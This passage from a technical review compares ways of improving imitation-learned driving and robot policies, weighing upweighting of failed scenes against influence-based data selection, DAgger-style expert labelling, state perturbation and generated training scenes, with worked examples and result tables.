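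Random perturbation probably does the most to prevent an exact fit. Kumar and colleagues perturbed only some training examples, but if they drew new shifts each time a scene came up, the policy often trained on a different version of the scene and could not memorise a fixed set of examples.

The copies of a failed scene would then no longer be identical. With w = 50, the policy would train on up to 50 differently shifted versions of the scene in each epoch, which would give it more examples of steering back to the human's path there. Any real benefit of CW-ERM could come partly from this additional perturbation. Developers could test this by keeping w = 50 but leaving the failed scenes unshifted.

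## Is the scene where the policy fails the one it should learn more from?

Even if extra weight changes what a network learns, CW-ERM may put that weight on the wrong scenes. It duplicates the scene where the rollout failed, but the failure may come from other scenes or from the quality of the recording.

### Why a policy fails in a scene it has trained on

Leaving simulator errors aside, the simplest cause of failure is that similar scenes are rare in the training data. If only five of 54,000 scenes show a car edging around a stopped bus, the policy has had little training on that maneuver, and extra copies of those scenes provide more.

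The policy may instead have learned a misleading cue from other scenes. Suppose cars at a junction nearly always set off together when the light turns green, and the policy learns to follow the car ahead instead of the light. It then runs a red light in a scene where the car ahead has its own green arrow. Extra copies of this scene can help, because the human driver waited, which contradicts the cue. Just Train Twice relies on the same effect when it copies pictures of waterbirds against land backgrounds. But the ordinary scenes that taught the cue stay in the training data, and CW-ERM never flags them because the policy drives well there.

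Copying a failed scene does not help when most of its steps fit the shortcut. In the yellow-light example, a policy that repeats its previous action is right at 119 of 120 steps. If that policy gets stuck and the developer copies the scene 20 times, the second training set contains 2,380 steps from this scene that fit the shortcut and 20 that contradict it, the same ratio as before.

The recording may also be a bad example. Suppose a distracted driver brakes late and stops just short of the car in front. A policy that copies this driver but brakes slightly later will crash, and w = 20 then gives this example of late braking twenty times as much weight in training.

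A policy may fail in a scene because the human driver reacted to something the policy cannot observe, such as a police officer signaling traffic to stop at a green light. The policy drives on and hits the crossing traffic. Its inputs look the same as at any other green light, so training on enough copies of the scene may teach it to stop at ordinary green lights too.

Rarity is the only cause of failure that clearly justifies adding more copies of the failed scene. Developers can't tell from a pass-or-fail simulator result whether rarity or something else caused the failure. To find out, they need to know which training recordings led the policy to act as it did.

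### Measuring the influence of a demonstration

The influence of a training example is the estimated change in a policy's performance when that example is given slightly more weight. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, calculate it for robots that learn by BC from human demonstrations. They give each rollout a return of 1 if the robot completes the task and −1 if it fails. The influence of a demonstration $\xi$ is then

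$$\Psi(\xi) = \left.\frac{dV}{d\omega}\right|_{\omega=0} = -\nabla V^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\xi)$$

where $V$ is the policy's expected return and $\omega$ is the extra weight on the demonstration. The gradient $\nabla \ell(\xi)$ shows how the loss on the demonstration depends on the policy's parameters. The Hessian $H$, which measures how sharply the total training loss curves, converts that gradient into the change in parameters that the extra weight would cause. The gradient $\nabla V$ then shows whether this change would raise or lower the return.

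A simple example is a policy with one parameter, the distance from an obstacle at which it starts to brake. Training with squared error on 120 demonstrations has set this distance to their average, 20 metres. Giving more weight to a demonstration where the driver starts to brake at 26 metres would raise the parameter, and giving more weight to one at 15 metres would lower it. If every extra metre adds 0.02 to the expected return, the influences of these demonstrations are 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 and 0.02 × (−5) = −0.10. Adding one more copy of a demonstration corresponds to $\omega$ = 1/120, so a copy of the first would raise the return by about 0.001 and a copy of the second would lower it by about as much. The second demonstration has a negative influence even if it comes from the scene where the policy crashed.

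For a real robot, nobody can calculate $\nabla V$ directly, because it depends on how the world responds to the robot's actions. Agia and colleagues avoid this with an identity from reinforcement learning that requires only rollouts and their outcomes:

$$\Psi(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\frac{R(\tau)}{T} \sum_{(s',a') \in \tau} \; \sum_{(s,a) \in \xi} \Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is a rollout, $R(\tau)$ is its return and $T$ is the number of steps. The action influence $\Psi_a$ measures how much more likely the policy would be to take action $a'$ in state $s'$ if the recorded pair $(s,a)$ had slightly more weight:

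$$\Psi_a\big((s',a'),(s,a)\big) = -\nabla \log \pi(a'|s')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(s,a)$$

For each rollout, the formula adds up how strongly a demonstration encouraged each action and divides the total by $T$. It then averages the results over all rollouts, adding those from successful rollouts and subtracting those from failed ones. Suppose the result is 2 for a successful rollout and 5 for a failed one. With only these two rollouts, the demonstration's estimated influence is (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5.

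The identity is exact only if training has reached a proper minimum of the loss, which seldom happens with large networks. Agia and colleagues also compressed each gradient to 4,000 numbers and approximated the Hessian. Their robots used diffusion policies, which produce an action by removing noise from a random one. For these policies, the most obvious approximation gave high scores to training examples that had little to do with the rollout, so the team used the gradients of a simpler quantity. Because of these approximations, the scores are better suited to ranking demonstrations than to predicting success rates.

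A developer can use the ranking to remove the lowest-scoring demonstrations or add the highest-scoring ones from a reserve. Either change may have a more lasting effect than extra weight, as removing photographs did in Byrd and Lipton's experiments.

### What CUPID found on a robot arm

In the TuckBox task, a robot arm had to move a box under a shelf. The human slid the box in 80 of the 120 demonstrations and lifted it into position first in the other 40. For the tests, Agia and colleagues made sliding unreliable by changing how the weight was distributed inside the box, which the camera could not detect. The original policy always slid the box and failed every time. The researchers scored the demonstrations using 25 rollouts, rebalanced the data and trained new policies, which succeeded in 84 to 88% of 25 tests. Policies trained on data chosen with knowledge of the better strategy did about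 as well.

CW-ERM would probably not have helped here. If the policy fails from every starting position, all the demonstrations enter the error set, each gets w copies, and sliding remains twice as common as lifting. CUPID can use the same failures because it traces them to the demonstrations that encouraged sliding. Both methods would need rollouts with the altered box, so neither protects against a change the developer has not yet encountered.

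In the Bookshelf task, the robot had to pull out a book, using a horizontal motion if the book was alone and a vertical one if another book lay on top. The 120 demonstrations contained a misleading cue:

| Background | Book alone, horizontal pull | Book on top, vertical pull |
|---|---|---|
| White | 60 | 20 |
| Dark | 0 | 40 |

With a white background, the original policy often pulled horizontally despite the book on top, which then fell. It succeeded in 11 of 25 tests (44%). After CUPID rebalanced the data, mainly by reducing the number of horizontal pulls against a white background, the policy succeeded in 21 of 25 (84%). Chance in the tests would produce a difference this large less than 1% of the time, but this does not account for variation between training runs.

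In this case, CW-ERM might have worked as well. If the original policy failed mostly in the 20 scenes with a white background and a book on top, w = 3 would have made their 20 vertical pulls count as 60, matching the 60 horizontal ones. Agia and colleagues did not test this.

How much selection helps depends on the data. In simulation, 15% of the demonstrations were enough for a simple lifting task, but removing almost any demonstration made a policy worse at placing a nut on a peg. Human quality ratings were also an unreliable guide. Another method selected more highly rated demonstrations than CUPID did, but the resulting policies performed no better and sometimes worse.

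### From robot arms to driving

CUPID's ranking settled after 25 to 50 rollouts for the two easier simulated tasks and 50 to 100 for a harder two-armed task. Driving policies fail much more rarely than the original policies did in TuckBox and Bookshelf. In the 2022 driving experiment, the perturbed baseline had 104 failures in about 18,000 test scenes. With a return of 1 for success and −1 for failure, more than 99% of the terms in CUPID's average would come from successful drives, so the scores would mostly reflect ordinary driving. Subtracting the average return first, a common correction in reinforcement learning, would make each failure count about 170 times as much as each success, so the ranking would depend heavily on about 100 failed drives.

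The amount of computation is another obstacle. Agia and colleagues report that scoring a whole data set takes about as much compute as training the policy. In *ATHENA* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the standard calculation took 8,055 GPU-hours for a billion-parameter robot model and nine hours of demonstrations. Further approximations reduced this to 26 GPU-hours. When trained on the best two-thirds of the demonstrations for six real-robot tasks, the model succeeded in 68% of 150 trials, compared with 60% for the full data and 50% for a random two-thirds. Chance could explain the gain over the full data, but is unlikely to explain the gain over random selection.

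CUPID also scores each demonstration separately, so its top choices can be near-duplicates. In *TUCO*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by choosing a set of demonstrations whose effects on individual rollouts differ from one another. They used this method to pick simulated demonstrations for training alongside real ones. In three real-robot tasks, success rates were 35 to 80 percentage points higher than with all the simulated demonstrations.

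### Removing demonstrations that resemble failures

Rollouts can also guide selection without an influence calculation. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, a method that trains a small classifier to tell whether a state came from a successful or a failed rollout. It then averages the classifier's predicted chance of success over every state in a demonstration and discards the demonstration if the average is below a threshold.

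Discarding demonstrations this way raised the success rate in a simulated task with a square peg from 80% to 94%, averaged over six mixtures of demonstrations. The rate still reached 92% with fewer than 100 rollouts in total. In four real-robot tasks, the gains were 15 to 40 percentage points. The discarded demonstrations were all successful, but many used techniques the robot could not copy reliably, such as grasping a pen by the edge of its cap.

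Demo-SCORE removes demonstrations that look like failed rollouts, which is nearly the opposite of what CW-ERM does. The difference makes sense if their failures have different causes. In the robot tasks, demonstrations differ mainly in technique, so one that looks like a failed rollout suggests poor technique. Driving scenes also differ greatly in difficulty, so a classifier trained on failed drives might just recognise busy junctions. Discarding those scenes would give the policy less practice in the situations where it needs more. Chen and colleagues warn that Demo-SCORE can narrow the range of states a policy handles well.

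Resemblance can mislead, as in the Bookshelf task, where the failed rollouts had a second book on top and the classifier appears to have attributed the failures to that book instead of the white background. Discarding demonstrations with a second book removes the examples that show the correct pull. In TuckBox, Agia and colleagues could not use Demo-SCORE because there were no successful rollouts to learn from. Their Bookshelf test somewhat disadvantaged the method because they took all the rollouts from one stage of training. In Chen and colleagues' own experiments, average success on the square peg fell from 94% to 89% when they did not check the classifier against rollouts from another stage.

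### Estimating the value of driving data

The closest counterpart to CUPID for driving is PAD (Policy-Aware Data Valuation), from Xu and colleagues. It selects additional training data from a pool of synthetic scenes made with *SimScale* (2025), in which a program drives on from altered states. The procedure is:

1. Train a planner on real recordings only.
2. Score its plans in 4,000 real calibration scenes held out from training. The score runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, traffic rules, progress and comfort.
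3. Convert each score into $A_j$, the number of standard deviations by which scene $j$ is above or below the average.
4. Estimate $g_{ij}$, the amount by which slightly more weight on synthetic example $i$ would reduce the planner's imitation loss in calibration scene $j$.
5. Calculate a value for each example, add the highest-ranked ones to the real data, and train the planner again.

The value is

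$$\psi_i = \sum_j A_j \, g_{ij}$$

Suppose there are two calibration scenes with scores of 90 and 50, so that $A$ is 1 for the first and −1 for the second. One synthetic example would reduce the loss by 0.3 in the first scene and 0.1 in the second, for a value of 0.2. Another would reduce it by 0.1 in the first and 0.3 in the second, for a value of −0.2. PAD ranks the first example higher, whereas weighting by a failure list would favor the second, because it would do more to improve imitation where the planner does badly.

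The negative weight is easier to justify in CUPID, where it makes the actions that the policy took in failed rollouts less likely. PAD uses no rollouts. It calculates supervised gradients from the reference path in each calibration scene, so a negative weight counts against examples that would help the planner follow the reference path in its worst scenes. Xu and colleagues argue that the ranking favours training effects associated with stronger driving, but they call the value a surrogate, not an estimate of the change in the driving score. Comparing this ranking with one that weights every calibration scene equally would show whether the negative weights help.

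### What PAD improved

The table shows results for DiffusionDrive, a planner that generates paths by diffusion. NavTest and NavHard are NAVSIM benchmarks, and NavHard is the harder of the two. Progress and comfort are two components of the NavTest score.

| Training data | NavTest | Progress | Comfort | NavHard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real only | 84.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 | 27.9 |
| Real and all synthetic | 85.5 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 31.3 |
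| Real and a random quarter | 85.7 | 96.7 | 79.0 | 29.2 |
| Real and PAD's best quarter | 88.3 | 96.6 | 87.9 | 32.9 |

PAD raised the score by 3.5 points on NavTest and 5.0 on NavHard compared with real data alone. Nearly all of the NavTest gain came from the progress component, since no other changed by more than 0.4 points. A random quarter of the synthetic data produced the same gain, so selection does not explain it.

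Some of the rise may not be real. For a planner called LTF trained only on real data, Xu and colleagues report a progress score of 95.1, but *Closed Loop Dynamic Driving Data Mixture for Real-Synthetic Co-Training* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 87.2. Part of the table may therefore have been computed with a different version of the scoring program.

The comparison with a random quarter avoids this problem. PAD was ahead by 3.7 points on NavHard and by 2.6 points on NavTest, where the gain came mostly from better comfort and fewer departures from the drivable area. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be luck.

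Selection also reduced the number of scenes that got worse. With all the synthetic data, DiffusionDrive scored lower than the planner trained only on real data in 32% of NavTest scenes. With the quarter that PAD selected, that share fell to 12%. For the other two planners, it fell from 45% to 12% and from 51% to 13%.

Xu and colleagues tested whether the values predict the effects of training by sorting the synthetic data into five equal groups, removing one group at a time and continuing to train DiffusionDrive from the same starting point. With all five groups, the score was 84.31.

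| Group removed | Change in NavTest score |
|---|---|
| Lowest values | +0.70 |
| Second lowest | +1.41 |
| Middle | −0.05 |
| Second highest | −0.40 |
| Highest values | −1.30 |

The groups came out in almost the order their values predict, and removing either of the two lowest-valued groups helped. With only five groups, a random ranking would match the observed order, or its reverse, this closely about 8% of the time. The test supports the values of large groups but does not show that PAD can rank individual scenes correctly.

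The best amount of synthetic data also varied between planners. DiffusionDrive did best with the top quarter, while LTF and a third planner, MeanFuser, did best with three-quarters. This fits the earlier finding that the three planners' rankings barely agree.

The robot experiments show more transfer. Agia and colleagues fine-tuned $\pi_0$, a large general-purpose robot model, on data chosen with a small policy, and it succeeded more often than when fine-tuned on the full data. They attribute this partly to some strategies, such as sliding the box, that would be unreliable for any policy. Removing poor demonstrations may therefore help every planner, even if the most useful examples differ between planners.

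### Choosing more scenes like the failures

Ruan and colleagues take a different approach in a system called AutoScale. They also choose from SimScale's synthetic data, but they look for scenes that resemble those where the planner scores badly. The priority of a synthetic scene $j$, given a calibration scene $i$, is

$$p_{ij} = (1 + \alpha_i)(1 - s_i)\cos(v_i, v_j)$$

where $s_i$ is the planner's score in the calibration scene on a scale from 0 to 1, and the cosine measures how similar the two scenes are. In the first round, $\alpha_i$ is 0. A synthetic scene with a similarity of 0.8 to a scene that scored 0.1 then has a priority of 0.72. One with a similarity of 0.95 to a scene that scored 0.9 has a priority of only about 0.1.

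After each round, AutoScale retrains the planner and measures its scores. From the second round on, it sorts the scenes into 64 clusters and uses the earlier results to predict which clusters would benefit most from more data. The term $\alpha_i$, between 0 and 1, raises the priority of those clusters. AutoScale estimates the value of data from actual retraining, whereas PAD uses gradients at a single point.

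On NavHard, AutoScale scored 33.5 with 100,000 synthetic scenes and 32.4 with 50,000, while PAD scored 32.9 with about 52,000. Xu and colleagues took AutoScale's results from the original paper because its code was not available, and the two groups chose scenes from different subsets of the SimScale data. A gap of half a point is too small to favour either method under those conditions.

AutoScale and PAD both beat random selection by about three to four points on NavHard. This near-tie is surprising because AutoScale favours scenes like the planner's failures, while PAD gives negative weight to improvements in such scenes. One possible explanation is that both gain mostly by leaving out flawed synthetic scenes, which matters less for a developer who is copying real recordings.

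### The case for a simple failure list

A failure list requires no gradients or Hessian, so it also works for a planner that combines a network with hand-written rules. Developers can add a new metric after an incident. CUPID's return is equally flexible, but its scores depend on approximations that are hard to check without retraining. The scores also describe the effect of small changes in weight, not changes as large as w = 20.

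An engineer can also check a failure list directly. If the error set contains 42 front collisions of twelve seconds each, watching them all takes less than ten minutes. The engineer can then copy the rare situations, delete the bad demonstrations, and note where the driver reacted to something missing from the policy's inputs. Influence scores would be most useful for finding misleading cues, which are harder to spot this way because the scenes the policy learned them from are not on the list.

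Developers could test this directly by training versions of the same planner on the same recordings, with extra copies of the failed scenes, the scenes with the highest influence, or randomly chosen scenes. Each version would copy the same number of scenes, use the same w and train for the same number of steps. The random copies would show the effect of repetition alone. Developers would repeat each version with several random seeds and compare closed-loop failures on the same held-out scenes, including failures that ordinary BC did not have. A further version could use a failure list that an engineer had checked, to show whether sorting failures by cause is worth the effort.

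No such experiment appears to exist. Agia and colleagues and Xu and colleagues compared their methods with random selection and other alternatives, but not with copying failed scenes. In the closest experiment, Ruan and colleagues ran AutoScale without its cluster predictions, so it chose synthetic scenes only for their resemblance to failures. DiffusionDrive then scored 85.2 on NavTest, against 84.2 with real data alone and 85.6 with the full method. Resemblance to failures accounted for most of the gain, although differences of a few tenths of a point could easily be noise.

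## How does it compare with adding new training data?

Upweighting a failed scene adds no examples of how to recover from states the human driver never reached, such as being half out of the lane beside a stopped bus. Other methods add such examples, but they need a source of correct actions for those states.

### Labelling the states the policy reaches

The best-known of these methods is Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in 2011. The steps are:

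1. Train a first policy by BC on the expert's recordings.
2. Let the current policy drive and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of those states.
4. Add the new pairs of state and action to all the earlier data.
5. Train the next policy on the combined data, then return to step 2.
6. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best in validation.

In the bus scene, the policy drifts towards the corner of the bus, and the expert labels every state on the way. The next policy then trains on these labels, which show how to brake or steer away from the corner, as well as on the human driver's example of waiting.

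The guarantee applies to the best of the N policies:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT(\varepsilon_N + \rho_N)$$

As before, $T$ is the number of steps and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost. The term $\varepsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy in the class could reach on the states from all N rounds. The regret $\rho_N$ is how much worse the N policies did on average, each on its own states, than that single policy would have done.

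A policy's extra cost is at most $uT$ times its error rate on the states it visits. The average of that error rate over the rounds is $\varepsilon_N + \rho_N$ by definition, so at least one policy has an extra cost of at most $uT(\varepsilon_N + \rho_N)$. With $T = 120$, $u = 1$, and $\varepsilon_N = \rho_N = 0.001$, this bound is 0.24, compared with 14.4 for BC in the general worst case. Unlike ALICE's guarantee, the bound does not require the expert to have visited the learner's states.

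The bound grows linearly with $T$ only if the regret shrinks towards zero over the rounds. As with ALICE's repeated rounds, ordinary neural network training generally does not ensure this. The error $\varepsilon_N$ can also be larger than BC's error on the recordings, because the combined data includes harder states. Like ALICE's bound, this one is weak if crashes make $u$ large.

CW-ERM takes one simulation pass and a second training run, while ten rounds of DAgger take ten of each, plus labels from an expert. Labelling every step of 54,000 twelve-second rollouts would take about 6.5 million labels per round, far too many for people to provide. A person would also have to choose a steering angle without feeling how the car responds, so developers usually use a program as the expert. In a simulator, this program can read the exact position and speed of every road user, which a camera-based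 policy has to infer from images.

### Good drivers can be poor teachers

*RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) found that such a program can drive almost perfectly and still give poor labels. The paper uses SimLingo, a camera-based model that drives in CARLA. Collisions cause about 80% of SimLingo's failures on Bench2Drive, a benchmark of 220 short routes. The expert program, PDM-Lite, succeeds on 92% of those routes.

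The researchers took states from just before SimLingo's collisions and simulated what PDM-Lite would have done. In about 30% of those states, PDM-Lite's plan still led to a collision. PDM-Lite follows a fixed path and reacts to moving road users mainly by braking, which does not help when the car is too close to stop.

Zhong and colleagues therefore changed the expert. It now also considers paths shifted to one side and, inside junctions, slowing down without stopping. A short simulation tests each combination, and the expert picks one that avoids the collision and stays in a permitted lane. If none does, it brakes fully on the original path. The expert also now ignores road users outside SimLingo's field of view, because SimLingo could not learn to react to them.

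They collected data in two runs, concentrating on routes where SimLingo did poorly. In one run, the expert took over after a failure, and they kept the two seconds before and after it. In the other, the expert normally took over when braking alone could no longer prevent a crash but a different plan still could. The two runs produced about 51,000 examples, or roughly 42 minutes of driving at 20 frames per second. They then fine-tuned SimLingo on three new examples for every old one.

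| Training after the base model | Driving score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 67.3% |
| Conventional DAgger with PDM-Lite | 87.9 | 66.7% |
| RoG-DAgger, only states after takeover | 88.1 | 68.0% |
| RoG-DAgger without the extra paths and speeds | 88.7 | 68.9% |
| Full RoG-DAgger | 90.3 | 73.5% |

Conventional DAgger raised the driving score but not the success rate. The full method succeeded on about 14 more routes than the base model, but that difference could be due to chance. Results on other benchmarks support a real improvement, as the driving score doubled from 22 to 44 on much longer routes and the success rate rose from 55% to 66% in unfamiliar scenarios.

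The revised expert drives worse than PDM-Lite, with a success rate of 82% on Bench2Drive, but the model trained on its labels drove better than the one trained on PDM-Lite's. The two versions also differed in when the expert took over, so the labels may not explain the whole difference. Leaving out the states before a takeover lowered the success rate by more than five points. Those states show how to prevent a failure, while the later ones mostly show how to recover from it.

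### Using rules as the teacher

A much simpler program can provide the labels if the policy mainly needs to learn to steer back. In the Lao Siji project, Gao, Liu and colleagues adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that could keep its lane but not turn at junctions. They first trained it on human recordings and then ran five rounds of rollouts. In each round, they retrained the policy from openpilot's original weights on all the data so far. They then let it drive once through each scene and kept the states before its first failure.

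In three of the rounds, a program drew a path from the car's current position back to the middle of its route, adjusted by up to half a metre to match where the human had driven in the lane. The path had to rejoin the route within two to three seconds without swerving too hard. If no such path existed, the state got no label. In the other two rounds, the states had no target path. Training only penalised the policy if its plan came within 30 centimetres of a road edge or another road user, and one of these rounds also penalised it for using the wrong lanes.

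Over five rounds, the policy's average score in 433 test scenes rose from 0.77 to 0.91. A score of 0 means a failure, and 1 means no failure and adequate progress. Most of the gain came in the first two rounds. The last three together added 0.027, and the fifth made no clear difference.

| Cause of failure | After training on recordings | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the road or route | 56 | 16 |
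| Front collision | 15 | 15 |
| Other | 20 | 4 |

The added states helped only with the behaviour that their labels covered. Front collisions did not change, because the program's labels never included slowing down. A separate rule, based on openpilot's estimate of the vehicle ahead, controlled the speed. Without that rule, front collisions rose to 76.

The labels also mattered more than the states themselves. In an earlier version trained without target paths, adding states with only the clearance penalty raised the score by 0.11. Keeping those states but switching off the penalty removed most of that gain.

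### Shifting the recorded car

State perturbation is the easiest way to add new states, because the developer creates them without letting the policy drive. Suppose the car was travelling at 10 metres per second in the middle of its lane. The developer shifts it 50 centimetres to the left and sets a target path that rejoins the human's path two seconds later. The car covers 20 metres in that time, so its path only has to angle to the right by about 1.4 degrees on average.

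Shifting the car's position to create new training data takes almost no extra computation if the policy receives coordinates. For a camera-based policy, the developer also has to generate an image from the shifted position. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (Yadav, Bohn and Meisen, 2026) cites DART (2017) and ChauffeurNet (2018) as early examples of this method, and warns that a shift can produce a state the car could not physically have reached.

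The developer also has to guess which errors the policy will make. Shifting the car sideways does not teach the policy what to do when it reaches a junction two seconds late and the traffic has changed. But sideways shifts seem very useful. In the CW-ERM study, perturbation removed 79% of front collisions before any scenes were copied.

Adding new data can help even a policy that already trains on its own rollouts. Gao, Liu and colleagues included about 70,000 recorded frames with the car shifted up to a metre off its path or turned a few degrees off its heading. When they left out these frames but kept every rollout, the score fell by 0.063. They suggest that shifted frames cover the area around the whole recorded path, while rollouts cover only the places where an earlier policy went, but they did not test this explanation.

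### Training drifted states towards the recorded path

Developers can let the policy drift and still use the human's path as the target. Yadav and colleagues did this with models that predict a car's path over the next six seconds. During training, the model predicts from a recorded state, follows its own prediction for two seconds, and predicts again from the position it reaches. It repeats this after four seconds. The target for each prediction is the rest of the recorded path, while the other road users move as they did in the recording.

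This needs no expert beyond the recordings, but each example takes up to three predictions instead of one. In the table, the models made a new prediction every half second and followed the first part of it. All figures are averages over five training runs.

| Data set | Collisions, recorded states only | Collisions, drifted states added | Left the road, recorded states only | Left the road, drifted states added |
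|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuScenes | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |
| DeepScenario | 4.46% | 2.92% | 22.28% | 8.62% |
| Argoverse 2 | 2.84% | 2.35% | 16.67% | 15.07% |

With frequent replanning, models trained with the added states had 17 to 35% fewer collisions than models trained without them. The two versions did about equally well when they followed a single prediction for all six seconds. On nuScenes, they also collided equally often for the first 1.5 seconds of frequent replanning, and the gap then widened. Both results would be expected if the added states mainly teach the model to correct its own drift. The models had no planned route to follow, so these rates are a poor guide to how often a finished driving system would crash.

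The method assumes that rejoining the human's path is still right after the car has drifted. If the human passed a traffic light just before it turned red and the policy is two seconds behind, the recorded path leads through a red light. Yadav and colleagues looked for abrupt corrections as a sign of unsuitable targets and found fewer than in ordinary training. Excessive jerk (a sudden change in acceleration) occurred in 0.10% of cases, compared with 0.44% in ordinary training.

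Gao, Liu and colleagues had less success with human targets. In an earlier version of their policy, directly imitating the human drives in the training scenes lowered the score by 0.071. Using the human's pace or path as the target for the policy's own states made no clear difference to the score, but each variant added at least three failures that were the policy's fault. They point out that the human's position, time and surrounding traffic in the recording differ from the policy's. Yadav and colleagues' rollouts last only six seconds, so the car has little time to get far ahead of or behind the human.

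### Backpropagating through the simulator

In the experiment by Yadav and colleagues, training treats each drifted state as fixed. With a differentiable simulator, training can also calculate how earlier actions led to that state. Urban Driver, a planner from 2022, uses this approach. The simulator and the loss are

$$s_{t+1} = f\big(s_t, \pi_\theta(s_t)\big), \qquad L(\theta) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert s_t - s_t^* \rVert$$

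where $f$ is the simulator, $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters and $s_t^*$ is where the human was at step $t$.

Suppose the car starts on the human's path and moves 0.3 metres to the left in the first step and another 0.2 metres in the second, so its errors are 0.3 and 0.5 metres. If the loss is the sum of the squared errors, its gradient with respect to the first movement is 2 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.6, because that movement contributed to both errors. If training treats the state after the first step as fixed, the gradient is only 2 × 0.3 = 0.6.

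Assigning later errors to earlier actions could help, since the decisive mistake often comes well before a crash, but it requires storing intermediate results for every step during training. A twelve-second rollout at ten steps per second needs memory for 120 passes through the network. The simulator must also have usable gradients, which are difficult to get for camera images and physical contact.

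Yadav and colleagues trained their model with and without gradients through the rollout. The version with gradients had its fewest collisions when it replanned at the interval used in training. The other version also worked well when it replanned more often than in training. The researchers suspect that gradients through the rollout let the model adjust early predictions to reach states where prediction is easy, instead of learning to recover. The pattern held for three training intervals, but they did not test the explanation.

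### Reinforcement learning on failed scenes

Reinforcement learning only needs a program that scores what the policy tries, so it does not require a correct action for each state. Huang and colleagues used it to train their FactorDrive model further on only the 4,910 NAVSIM samples where, after ordinary training, the model's plan scored below 80 out of 100.

For each sample, training compares eight candidate answers, each with its own plan. The reward combines driving quality, closeness to the human's path and a correct output format. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

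$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If one plan has a reward of 0.9 and the other seven have 0.5, the best plan has an advantage of about 2.6 and the others about −0.4. The best plan becomes more likely even if it differs from what the human did. Duplicating the failed scene could not have this effect, because the human's path would remain the only target.

The model's NAVSIM score rose from 88.4 to 91.0, and it still reached 90.7 without the method's compute-intensive search for good answers. Huang and colleagues credit the targeted selection of hard samples for the improvement. Separating the effect of selection from that of reinforcement learning itself would require training in the same way on 4,910 randomly chosen samples.

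All of these plans start from recorded frames, so the model tries new actions but never continues from the states they lead to. In the World Engine comparison, this kind of training raised the open-loop score but not the closed-loop success rate. The success rate improved clearly only when the model drove through rebuilt and altered scenes.

### Making new scenes from failures

Developers can also use a failure list to decide which scenes to create. *CorrectAD* by Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2025) starts from recorded scenes in which a model's planned path would hit something. A vision-language model, which processes images and text, describes the likely cause. The system then looks for similar scenes in the training data, takes their road layouts and vehicle positions, and generates new camera video that matches them.

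On the nuScenes data set, CorrectAD cut the average collision rate of the UniAD model from 0.31% to 0.19%, but that of a second model, VAD, only from 0.22% to 0.20%. Ma and colleagues also tested AIDE, which finds and automatically labels similar recordings instead of generating video. With AIDE, UniAD's rate fell to 0.28% and VAD's did not change. New images therefore seem to help more than reusing similar recordings, at least for UniAD. However, these figures come from checking plans against recorded traffic, so they do not show whether the models drive better. CorrectAD also takes its layouts from existing recordings, so it adds mostly new views of familiar situations rather than new states.

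*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that edits the traffic in an ordinary scene so that, for example, another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes hard. The system then computes a response that starts only once the danger is visible and avoids the collision. This response becomes the training label.

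They fine-tuned a model called Diffusion Planner on its original data, with one added scene for every eight original ones. The table shows how often it failed in 616 critical test scenes, averaged over three training runs. The last column shows how its progress changed in the same scenes without the danger, relative to training on the original data alone.

| Added data | Failures in critical scenes | Change in progress, ordinary scenes |
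|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – |
| Scenes before editing | 40.5% | +1.3 points |
| Generated critical scenes | 34.0% | −1.1 points |
| Generated scenes, 1.5-second gap in the label | 26.7% | −3.7 points |
| Same gap, with harder braking by the car ahead | 24.2% | −4.2 points |

The fall from 36.8% to 34.0% probably overstates the benefit, because Zeng and colleagues selected test scenes in which either the published planner or the one trained only on its original data failed or nearly failed. This puts the 36.8% baseline at a disadvantage. Comparisons among the planners trained on added scenes do not have this problem. Planners trained on generated scenes did 6.5 percentage points better than those trained on the same scenes before editing.

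The label made more difference than the generator. Requiring the car to stay at least 1.5 seconds behind the other vehicle lowered the failure rate by another seven percentage points. The failure rate was even lower, at 21.7%, with another generator whose gap the developers also raised to 1.5 seconds. But longer gaps also made the planner more cautious in ordinary scenes. A developer who copies recordings cannot choose a safer label, because if the human followed too closely, every copy does too.

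### Why AutoVLA hit more pedestrians after training

Luo and colleagues tested two ways of adding data to the same models, using scenes where pedestrians step out from behind a parked vehicle. The rule-based expert slows to 4 metres per second before reaching the parked vehicle, whether or not there is a pedestrian, and brakes half a second after a pedestrian appears.

In the first stage, the expert drove, and the researchers rendered camera images along its path and trained the model to predict where the expert would go next. They added 500 pedestrian scenes in the first of five rounds and 400 in each later round, with more scenes in the categories where the model had failed most. About 80% of the training data remained ordinary recordings. Because the expert drove, the model trained on new situations but not on states produced by its own driving.

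In the second stage, the model drove through scenes built from those earlier events, and the expert computed a plan from each state the model reached near the pedestrian. Those plans became the new labels, as in DAgger. The table shows results from 163 test scenes that the model drove in simulation. A safe passage means the car got past the pedestrian's path without a collision or other failure.

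| Model | Measure | Before | After expert's states | After one round on its own states | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Hit the pedestrian | 35.6% | 74.9% | 13.5% | 12.3% |
| AutoVLA | Safe passage | 59.5% | 22.7% | 68.7% | 78.5% |
| ReCogDrive | Hit the pedestrian | 43.6% | 9.8% | 8.0% | 4.9% |
| ReCogDrive | Safe passage | 15.3% | 42.9% | 84.7% | 85.9% |
| LAW | Hit the pedestrian | 0% | 0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
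| LAW | Safe passage | 0% | 22.7% | 36.8% | 42.3% |

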